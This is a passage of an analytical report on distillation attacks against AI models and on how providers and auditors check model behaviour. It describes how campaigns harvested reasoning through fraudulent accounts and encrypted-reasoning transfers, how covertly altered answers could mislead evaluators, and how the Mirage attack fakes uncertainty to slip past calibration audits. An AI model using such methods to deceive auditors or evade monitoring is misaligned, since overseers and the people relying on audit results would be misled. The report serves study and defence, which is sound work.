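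The difference shows up in the training arithmetic. Each example pushes the student's logits by the gap between the target probabilities and the student's own. If an untrained student gives each of three classes a probability of one third, the pushes are as follows.

| Class | Push from the answer "dog" | Push from the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | +0.67 | +0.57 |
| Wolf | -0.33 | -0.24 |
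| Truck | -0.33 | -0.32 |

Training on the answer alone lowers wolf and truck equally. Even if the student already matched the teacher, this training would add another 0.10 to dog each time, whereas training on the probabilities would leave the student unchanged.

If the teacher samples its answers, an attacker who sees only text can get the same information by asking repeatedly, since the teacher will answer "wolf" about nine times in 100. But estimating that probability of 0.09 with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 820 replies, while a single reply with logprobs includes it.

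Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, whose 2015 paper made the method popular, also raised the temperature of both models during training. At a temperature of 2, the husky probabilities become 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, so the student pays more attention to the unlikely classes. It then minimises

T² Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where T is the temperature and p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at that temperature. The sum is zero only when the two models agree. The T² makes up for the weaker pushes that a high temperature produces.

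In one of their experiments, a speech recogniser trained on all the data with ordinary labels classified 58.9% of short slices of sound correctly. When trained on only 3% of the data, it classified 44.5% correctly. Replacing the labels on that 3% with a teacher's probabilities raised the figure to 57.0%, recovering most of the lost accuracy.

A language model makes a choice like this at every token, so a 500-token answer with the top 20 logprobs for each token contains 10,000 logprobs. Each list still leaves out the less likely options. If an attacker saw only the top two probabilities in the husky example and rescaled them to add up to 1, the student would be trained to give "truck" a probability of zero. Grouping everything outside the list into one "other" class avoids that error, and an attacker who had mapped the output layer could work out the missing values.

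Probabilities are harder for a rival company to use than text. Matching them token by token is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens, which models from different companies usually don't. Text can train a student model regardless of how it divides text into tokens. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that authorised distillation can draw on the teacher's internal probabilities or hidden states, while adversarial distillation often has only the outputs.

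### The accusations

Three American developers reported attacks in February 2026. Google described a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests against Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest outputs.

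In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
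| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

That is roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy developer could easily reach. The companies bought access through proxy services, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts that target one narrow skill.

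DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest, asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produced reasoning to train on without access to the original reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric and could use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Hiding logprobs does not protect these grades, because Claude gives them in plain text.

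On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) widened the accusation to six companies in a joint advisory, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. They say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

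Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek collected the data from late 2024 to mid-2025, but it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, among the source models. It also describes the data as training material for DeepSeek's R1, which it dates to early 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of R1, or they may have grouped several campaigns under one date range. Either way, the list doesn't reliably show which data went into which model.

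OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract "protected reasoning", the company's name for its models' hidden working. The operators moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked a model to transcribe it, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report. They did not break OpenAI's encryption. The activity began in early July. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests, a figure that counts all attempts, whether or not they succeeded.

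### The replies and the evidence

Chinese officials reject the accusations. When the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns in April (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026), the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The Ministry of Commerce answered the September advisory within a day. It said the allegations lacked factual and legal grounds and described distillation as a neutral, widely used technique (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*).

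The ministry is right about the technique, and on the American side both Anthropic and the agencies call distillation legitimate in itself. They object to false accounts, broken terms of service and the scale of the copying, and outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. This would be strong evidence, but it rests on network addresses and request records that Anthropic holds. OpenAI attributed the core of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence.

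### What the distillers took

The accounts describe the theft of text, especially reasoning. Anthropic's February post doesn't mention logprobs, and Claude's API doesn't return any. OpenAI's July case concerned hidden reasoning, and OpenAI's API doesn't return logprobs when a model reasons. The agencies list writing, mathematics, software engineering and fine-tuning data among what DeepSeek and Moonshot took, but not token probabilities.

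Some distillers could still have collected probabilities. The NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash among Moonshot's sources, and both have offered logprobs. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose open weights give access to every logit. Moonshot may therefore have trained on probabilities in some cases, but no public account shows that it did.

This is only weak evidence that logprobs are of little use to a distiller, because the attackers took what the APIs offered, and the models they most wanted to copy returned text without logprobs. It is better evidence that withholding logprobs did not stop companies from distilling Claude through millions of exchanges. A provider that cites distillation as its reason for hiding probabilities would need to show that they add substantially to what a distiller can already learn from the text, and the public record of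 these campaigns doesn't show that.

### How much hidden reasoning is worth

For reasoning, there is at least one measurement, from an experiment in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November. The experiment used two copies of the same student model. The teacher, a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One student trained on the summaries of the teacher's reasoning that ordinary users see, and the other trained on the full reasoning. Both then went through light reinforcement learning. The table gives their scores in per cent on two cybersecurity tests, as 日本時事新聞 reproduces them. These scores are for the largest allowance for the student's own reasoning, about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count.

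| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The student trained on full reasoning scored higher in every row. But on SEC-bench Pro, the student trained on summaries rose from near zero to about four fifths of the other student's score after a little more training. With a much smaller allowance of about 16,000 tokens, it scored higher on ExploitBench, 18.0 to 13.6. OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning limits the transfer of ability, and the results support this for students that can think at length. The published scores don't include the student's level before distillation, so readers can't tell how much ability it gained from the summaries.

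In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that simple attacks using data easily available from current APIs, followed by reinforcement learning, improved a student's reasoning as much as attacks that extract the full hidden traces. They think a defence probably fails if it leaks enough for an attacker to reconstruct the reasoning approximately. OpenAI's experiment still showed a gap of eight to ten points after reinforcement learning, so the two results differ on how much the exact trace helps. Both suggest that testing a defence immediately after distillation can make it look stronger than it is.

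### The defences of October and November

Anthropic announced its new defences first, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October. It says early evidence points to a cut of around 90 to 99% in the data that distillers harvest. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same range expressed as a ratio. The figure can only cover distillation that Anthropic recognises, so it would exclude any campaign that passed for ordinary traffic.

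One defence is a two-stage classifier that detects attempts to extract reasoning. 日本時事新聞 reports that it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, and that Anthropic still charges for blocked requests. On a service with 100 million requests a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean up to 100,000 wrong refusals. Customers whose work involves writing about a model's reasoning would be wrongly refused far more often than those who ask for recipes.

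OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for their reasoning and runs classifiers on both inputs and outputs. The output classifiers check a model's answers and the instructions it sends to external tools, since reasoning could leak through either. The API ties each piece of encrypted reasoning to the conversation that produced it, which blocks the July method. It also stops older, less protected models from reading a newer model's reasoning.

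OpenAI tested this by having six models try to extract reasoning. The attacking models changed their approach as they went and saw only what an outside user would see. Their average success rates fell sharply between September's GPT-6 Astra and November's GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
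| Reasoning from the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The model and the defences both changed between the two columns, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of either, but the combined improvement is very large. If each of the 16,000 requests in July had been one attack, about 8,600 would have succeeded at the first column's rate and about 32 at the second's.

Attackers can also send more requests, so OpenAI also targets whole networks of accounts, banning thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. OpenAI's document gives no rate of wrongly blocked requests, according to 日本時事新聞, so outsiders can't compare how OpenAI's and Anthropic's defenses affect honest users.

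### What the defences cost overseers

Overseers who worry about misuse also have reason to want these defences to work. Both companies argue that a student model copies its teacher's abilities without its safeguards, so a distilled model may help with an attack that the original would refuse.

But the new defences also remove a signal, because a reasoning model's doubts may appear only in its reasoning. The developer O'Shei (2026) makes a related complaint about AI agents in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, arguing that the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and that hiding it lets a bad process run longer before anyone stops it. O'Shei offers no data. Users of OpenAI's models could not read the full reasoning before November either, so the objection is to an existing policy that the new defences enforce more strictly.

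The change to conversation histories could affect tests. If a developer edits an earlier message, shortens a tool's output or replaces old messages with a summary, the API now discards the reasoning that came after the edit. The model has to reason again, which costs more and can make its answers worse. A common way to study behaviour is to rewind a conversation, alter one message and see what the model does differently. On the new models, the lost reasoning may cause part of any difference. A tester could control for this by making a trivial edit to the same message and measuring how much the behaviour changes.

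OpenAI's revised usage policies, in force since 20 November, also explicitly forbid attempts to extract protected reasoning. An outside auditor would probably need OpenAI's permission to check whether a model's summary matches its actual reasoning.

### When an evaluator looks like a distiller

The September advisory contains the most troubling proposal for overseers. As one of three immediate actions, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts" to make the data less valuable. Jiang's *DistillGuard* divides defences that act on a model's outputs into those that perturb the outputs, those that poison them and those that limit the information they contain. Withholding logprobs belongs to the last group and is visible to everyone, whereas perturbation and poisoning work best when the recipient doesn't notice them.

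An evaluator can easily look like a distiller. The agencies tell companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive prompts about one narrow skill. Safety tests often have both features. Measuring semantic entropy requires asking the same question ten times, and measuring a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes hundreds of thousands of samples.

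Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly, but the provider has flagged the evaluator's account as suspicious and secretly spoils one in ten of the answers it receives. The evaluator would measure about 810 correct answers. Sampling error on such a test is only about ten questions, so the result would look reliable. The model would also look overconfident, because answers given with 90% confidence would be right only 81% of the time. A monitor that tracks changes to the model could raise an alarm even though every other customer was still getting the original answers.

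Errors in the other direction, where an evaluator underestimates a model, are more dangerous. Companies most want to protect skills such as finding flaws in software, so they would have most reason to weaken the answers that reveal them. An evaluator testing for those skills would find a less capable model, and might report that it was safe to release to people who would receive the unaltered version. *The Distillation Game*, by Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, describes the underlying trade-off, which is that the outputs that make a model more useful can also make it easier to imitate. The defence it proposes suppresses the outputs that would teach a student model most, and an evaluator could well need those same outputs.

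Distillers may be better than evaluators at noticing the alterations. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies already run sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures, and switch automatically to another route when one is blocked. A small audit group with one account has nothing to compare its answers with. It could open a second account, slowly send the same questions, and compare the answers, but the cheap identity test by Fang and colleagues deliberately tolerates small differences. Where an API returns logprobs, a few requests from each account might reveal an alteration made inside the model. The strongest models don't return logprobs, so their evaluators have lost the quickest way to check.

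The defences that Anthropic and OpenAI have described in detail mostly involve refusing requests or discarding reasoning, which harms a test much less than altering answers would. An evaluator can count refusals and report them separately, but can't correct for a wrong answer that looks like the model's own. What else the companies do is less clear. In February, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards "designed to reduce the efficacy of model outputs for illicit distillation" without affecting legitimate customers, and subtly altering answers would fit that description.

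A provider could exempt evaluators' accounts from altered responses and tell evaluators when its defences change. This would protect the evaluators it knows about, but not academics or journalists testing through ordinary accounts, whose results are valuable partly because the provider doesn't know who they are.

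## Access for auditors and proofs that reveal less

A provider that withholds probabilities from every customer also withholds them from overseers. It could instead give vetted auditors signals that the public never sees, or prove a fact about its model without releasing the signals behind it. Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators much deeper access in autumn 2026. Proofs already take little computation for small models but still take a lot for large ones.

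### How much access an audit needs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only send prompts and read replies can't examine a model rigorously. An auditor with access to the weights and activations can run stronger attacks and look inside the model for the causes of a behaviour. Fine-tuning can show whether safety training removed an ability or only hid it.

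Results from earlier sections support this argument. Obeso and colleagues' probes caught invented facts that semantic entropy missed, and Angell and colleagues needed a model's weights to estimate, from few samples, how often it gives rare harmful answers.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. According to the paper, this access has three advantages: queries produce evidence about the system itself, the same test works on any model regardless of its internals, and the risk is lower than with stronger access. The paper counts access to log probabilities as a separate level and leaves open when an auditor needs more than text.

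The two papers are compatible, since a minimum level of access can still be too little for a particular question. MASK, for example, uses only text to test for outright lies under pressure, but measuring a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 answers takes far less computation with access to probabilities. The level of access should therefore depend on what the auditor wants to find out.

### What a thief could take from an auditor

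The main objection to richer access is that attackers can steal it from auditors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reports that attackers stole an API key from it in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit (METR, 2026). In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that no sensitive information got out, but it considers both incidents near misses and has increased its spending on security.

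The stolen key worked only on public models, so it gave the thief the same access a paying customer has. A key that returned every logit would be more useful to a thief. For a model with a width of 4,096, five replies of 1,000 tokens would be enough to map the output layer. That alone does little harm, but the thief could also collect full distributions for distillation.

A provider could limit the damage by giving auditors the top 20 logprobs without logit bias. That would be enough for logprob tracking and probably for most lie detectors. To measure rare outputs, auditors would also need logprobs for text they supply, which the old "echo" option provided. But echo would also make membership inference easier for a thief, so a provider might reserve it for auditors who work on its premises.

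Anthropic and OpenAI have had auditors work on their premises. This removes the risk of a stolen key, but the auditors then depend on the company for desks, laptops and computing power.

### Anthropic and METR

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six people, who get company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish its results. Anthropic can't veto the reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

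Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, such as details of computing power and training. An evaluator who has seen the evidence can instead give the public a reasoned conclusion.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is an early example of how much the public may have to take on trust. It assesses how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it included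 a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

An earlier METR review had no redactions, although its terms were worse. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from a single internal document, and Anthropic could have vetoed or cut anything they wrote. Anthropic asked for no cuts, probably because the reviewers had seen much less secret information, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. Deeper access gives an evaluator better evidence for a conclusion, but readers may see a smaller share of that evidence.

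Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) that there are no standards yet for what information such evaluators should receive or how they should report their findings. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years, so early choices about access could become the norm.

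### OpenAI's four assessors

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI published principles for outside assessors in September. One principle is that the company should have time to fix problems before publication. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which it calls embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of most of the work. The table also draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

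| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | Training runs, through the model's internals | Its own interpretability platform, run on OpenAI's models |
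| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from checkpoints, transcripts of training and tests, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, past transcripts and safety documents |

The scale is modest. Six people from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce has six weeks from early December. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

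The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research says redactions can cover the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

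The strictest published restriction applies to Transluce. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. The public therefore would not find out if the internal model behaved worse than the released ones. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise. Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

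### What the agreements leave out

Transluce's published terms do not mention logprobs, and neither do the passages Mowshowitz quotes on what Apollo Research and METR can use at OpenAI. Anthropic's phrase "employee-like access" does not specify which signals METR's staff can obtain at Anthropic.

Some of the assessors may not need to be given a model's probabilities, because anyone who can read its activations and output layer can calculate them all. Goodfire, which studies model internals, may well be able to do this. But an assessor with permission to sample from a model may receive only text.

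Whether assessors get logprobs or only text could decide what they can find in the time available. To find out whether a checkpoint produces a particular sentence once in 100,000 replies, METR would need hundreds of thousands of samples if it had only text, but logprobs for a text it supplied would take far less work. Transluce is examining how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, and the self-report method of Hollinsworth and colleagues would need only two logprobs for each suspected lie.

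Under its terms, Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI declined. If it asks for logprobs, outsiders should learn whether OpenAI declined.

The raw reasoning that Transluce will see may be more useful than logprobs for some purposes, because a model's doubts may appear only there. Unlike an ordinary auditor, Transluce could also check whether the summaries that customers read match it.

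Embedded assessors probably also avoid one of the problems that distillation defences create, since a company has no reason to spoil the answers it gives to invited testers. But they can't easily tell whether customers are getting the model they tested. Checking that requires outside monitoring or some form of proof.

### Faked uncertainty

An institution could also gain by reporting too much uncertainty rather than too little, as Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Confidential Guardian*. In their example, a lender wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. It lowers its model's confidence on those people, so the model abstains on their applications. The lender then sends them into a slow review with extra demands, which many will abandon. Regulators see few rejections and a model that seems careful.

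The attack, called Mirage, is a change to the model's training. For everyone outside the targeted group, the model trains in the usual way. For those inside it, the training pushes the model's probabilities towards a nearly flat distribution that still slightly favours the right answer:

correct answer: ε + (1 - ε)/C

each other answer: (1 - ε)/C

Here C is the number of possible answers, and ε controls how strongly the model still favours the right one. This ε is unrelated to the one in differential privacy. With two possible answers, "will repay" and "won't repay", and an ε of 0.2, the target probability is 0.6 for the correct answer and 0.4 for the other. If the lender has the model abstain below 0.7, it will abstain on nearly everyone in the group.

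An auditor who measures accuracy will find nothing wrong, because the right answer still has the highest probability. In the loan experiment, the attack targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. The model's accuracy on this group was 93.6% before the attack and 93.7% after it.

Proving that the confidence score came from the model wouldn't help either. Rabanser and colleagues show mathematically that, for any standard feed-forward network, someone can build another that behaves identically except in a chosen region, where it adds fixed amounts to the logits. The altered model really does output low confidence there, so the proof would still pass. A proof that the training was honest would rule this out, but existing methods are practical only for simple models.

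### Checking calibration without seeing the model

Mirage does leave a trace, which is that the model is right far more often than its confidence implies. Confidential Guardian looks for this with a calibration check. The auditor runs the model on reference data with known answers, sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

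ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) |accuracyₘ - confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total.

Suppose the reference data has 1,000 loan applicants. Twenty belong to the targeted group, and the model predicts correctly for 19 of them while reporting a confidence of 0.6. Another 20 are genuinely borderline cases with the same confidence, and the model gets 12 of them right. The bin containing these 40 applicants has an accuracy of 31/40, or 0.775, which is 0.175 above the reported confidence. This gap adds only 0.007 to the overall calibration error because the bin holds 4% of the applicants. An auditor should therefore check each bin separately, as the method does.

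A lender may not want to show an auditor its model, so the check runs inside a zero-knowledge proof. In this procedure, one party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that hidden information has a certain property, without revealing anything else about it. The procedure must guarantee that an honest prover can always convince the verifier, that a dishonest prover can't convince it of a false claim, and that the verifier learns nothing beyond the fact being proved, even if it cheats.

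In this case the hidden information is the model, and the property is that no bin has a calibration error above a public limit. The lender first commits to its model, which prevents it from changing the model later without letting the auditor see it. For each reference example, the lender proves that the hidden prediction came from the committed model. It then proves that it put the prediction in the right bin and added up the results correctly. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

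The whole audit reveals only one yes or no, far less than any API in the earlier comparison. A single reply with 20 logprobs contains 20 numbers. An auditor who repeated the audit with many different datasets would learn a little more each time, so a provider would want to limit the number of runs.

### Results and running cost

The researchers tried the attack and the check on one synthetic dataset and four real ones. The table covers the real ones, and its fourth column gives the calibration error in the bin that the attack targeted.

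| Task | Targeted group | Accuracy before and after | Error in the bin | Time per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a loan be repaid? | Under 35, low credit score, home improvement loan | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.11 | 0.42 seconds |
| Does a person earn over $50,000? | Married people in professional jobs | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.09 | 0.73 seconds |
| How old is the person in a photo? | White men | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.33 | 333 seconds |
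| What kind of thing is in a photo? | Willow trees | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.58 | Under 333 seconds |

The overall calibration error rose in every case, from 0.009 to 0.029 for the loans and from 0.066 to 0.182 for the photos that included willows. The second rise is too large to come from the willows alone, because they make up 1% of that dataset, and altering 1% of the predictions can't change the overall error by more than 0.02. The extra training must have changed the model's confidence on other photos as well. A more careful attacker might avoid this, and then the overall error would barely change.

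The proofs for the loan and income models take little computing time. With 1,000 reference examples, the loan audit would take about seven minutes on the researchers' laptop and exchange 2.8 gigabytes of data. The age audit would take nearly four days and exchange 1.3 terabytes. The figures for the photo models are partly estimates. The age model was a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters. Large language models have thousands of times as many, so checking a frontier model this way would need a much more efficient kind of proof.

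### Why the reference data matters

A calibration check can detect faked uncertainty only if the reference data includes people from the targeted group, but the auditor doesn't know who is in that group. In the loan dataset the group was about 2% of applicants, so 1,000 random examples would include about 22 of its members. If the lender targeted one applicant in 1,000, the auditor would probably have only one or two examples, too few to distinguish faked uncertainty from chance. When the researchers removed members of the group from the reference data, detection got worse on every dataset.

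If the auditor supplies the data, the lender can't choose easy cases, but collecting examples the lender has never seen takes time and money. Letting the lender supply the data is cheaper, but the auditor then has to trust that it is representative. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this second option for settings where nobody expects cheating, such as a hospital that checks its own systems.

An attacker might also be able to hide the trace by averaging it with other applicants' results. In the example above, the lender could make the model also report 0.6 for 70 applicants whose chances are fifty-fifty. The model would be right about 35 of them and 19 of the 20 targeted people, which is 54 out of 90, or exactly 0.6, so the bin would pass the calibration check. The lender would lose nothing, since the model abstains below 0.7 anyway. To catch this, the auditor would have to check calibration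 separately for groups such as young applicants, which again requires some idea of whom the lender might target.

A failed check also doesn't prove dishonesty, and Rabanser and colleagues advise treating it as a reason to investigate. They assume that the model was well calibrated before any attack, which would often be wrong for chat models because post-training tends to make them overconfident. An auditor could allow for this by looking only at bins where accuracy exceeds confidence, since Mirage makes a model underconfident. All the experiments used classifiers with a fixed list of answers, so adapting the check to free text would require a way to mark the answers and group them by meaning.

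Finally, the audit covers the model that the lender committed to, which may not be the one that handles real applications. The lender could close this gap by proving that each decision came from the committed model. At 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes per applicant, this would be feasible.

### Proving which model answered

Language model providers could make the same promise about each reply. One way is hardware attestation, which relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip signs a record of the code and weights it has loaded, and a customer can compare this record with the one for the approved model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes this as having less performance overhead than zero-knowledge proofs but depending on specific hardware. The provider has to install suitable chips and agree to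 use them this way, and the customer has to trust the chipmaker.

The other way is a proof of inference, in which the provider commits to a model and then proves that a particular reply came from it. Customers don't have to trust any hardware. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that does this for mixture-of-experts models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes two cases that it would expose: a routing service that secretly uses a cheaper model, and an attacker who tampers with the text on its way to the user. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. If price rose in proportion to computation, a reply that normally costs 1 cent would cost 70 to 95 cents with a proof.

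Few customers would pay that for every reply, but a provider could prove a random one in 1,000, which would add 7% to 10% to its costs. If it were using a substitute for 10% of traffic, 29 randomly chosen replies would have a 95% chance of including at least one that it couldn't prove. Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of requests at first, and at that rate the same chance would require about 370 replies. The provider must not be able to predict which replies it will have to prove, and it would have to keep enough data about every reply to prove it later.

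The table compares the methods by cost and by the cooperation they require.

| Method | Cost | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only monitoring with near-tied prompts | About $2 a year for hourly checks of one endpoint | Nothing, as long as users can set the temperature and the reasoning is visible |
| Hardware attestation | Lower than for proofs of inference | Run the model on suitable chips and share the signed records |
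| Proof of inference | 70 to 95 times ordinary inference | Commit to a model and produce proofs |
| Proof of calibration | From under a second to minutes per example, for small models | Commit to a model, run the reference data and produce proofs |

The methods that give the firmest evidence require the most cooperation, so they are less useful against a provider that has something to hide. Resellers are a partial exception, because if a developer attached proofs to its replies, a reseller could pass them on but couldn't forge them for a different model. Hosts of open-weight models, whose endpoints changed most often in the monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues, could also benefit, since customers could check that the commitment matches the published weights.

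Attestation and proofs of inference show that a model is the one the provider committed to, but not that it is safe. Someone still has to test the model, and an embedded assessor is well placed to do that. In a case like Grok's, where the provider changed the instructions, the commitment would help only if it also covered the system prompt.

In principle, proofs could also give overseers most of the benefit of logprob tracking without releasing any logprobs. The provider would run the auditor's one-token prompt each hour and prove that the average logprobs had moved by less than an agreed amount since the last audit. The auditor would learn only whether the change was below that amount. Hourly tracking costs $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, so if FlashProve's overhead were the same for such short requests, the proofs would raise the total to between $10 and $13 a year.

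## Comparing forms of uncertainty reporting

A full list of logits lets an overseer run almost every test in the earlier sections, while a proof gives only a yes or a no. Attackers also gain most from the logits and least from the proof. The forms in between differ in how much useful information they give overseers and attackers. The fourth column of the table shows what an attacker must do to recover the information the provider withheld.

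| Form of report | Oversight use kept | Known leak | Attacker's cost of a workaround | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full logits | Nearly all, including rare outputs and signatures | Output layer, hidden prompts, membership, distillation targets | None | Strong |
| Top-k logprobs | Change tracking, lie detection, simple hallucination checks | Numerical precision, membership; the output layer if users also have logit bias | Many biased queries to reach unlisted tokens | Strong |
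| Rounded or noisy scores | Most thresholds and rankings | Nearly the same as exact scores if the rounding is fine | Little; averaging removes fresh noise | Good for small classifiers, thin for language models |
| Coarse bands | Thresholds that sit on a band's edge | Where the edges lie | A search for each edge | Indirect |
| Verbalised confidence | Warnings that any user can read | Feedback for adversarial searches | None; the model states it | Moderate; reliability varies by model |
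| Prediction sets | A chosen rate of coverage | Some membership information | Repeated queries near the cut-off | Moderate, mostly for classifiers |
| Abstention | Sending doubtful cases to a person | Which side of a threshold the confidence is on | A search for inputs near the threshold | Indirect |
| Repeated sampling | Semantic entropy and checks of common behaviour | The same probabilities, but slowly | 1,600 samples for one probability of 0.2, to within about 0.01 | Strong for common answers |
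| Restricted access | Whatever the auditor negotiates | Everything the auditor can see, if a thief gets in | A stolen key or a dishonest insider | Weak; the main agreements date from autumn 2026 |
| Proofs | One agreed fact | One yes or no per run | No known workaround if the method's assumptions hold | Strong in theory; calibration proofs cover only small models |

### What rounding costs each side

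The simplest way for a provider to reveal less is to report fewer digits. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested this on small classifiers. One of their targets was logistic regression, in which the confidence p depends on the inputs x in a simple way:

ln(p / (1 - p)) = w·x + b

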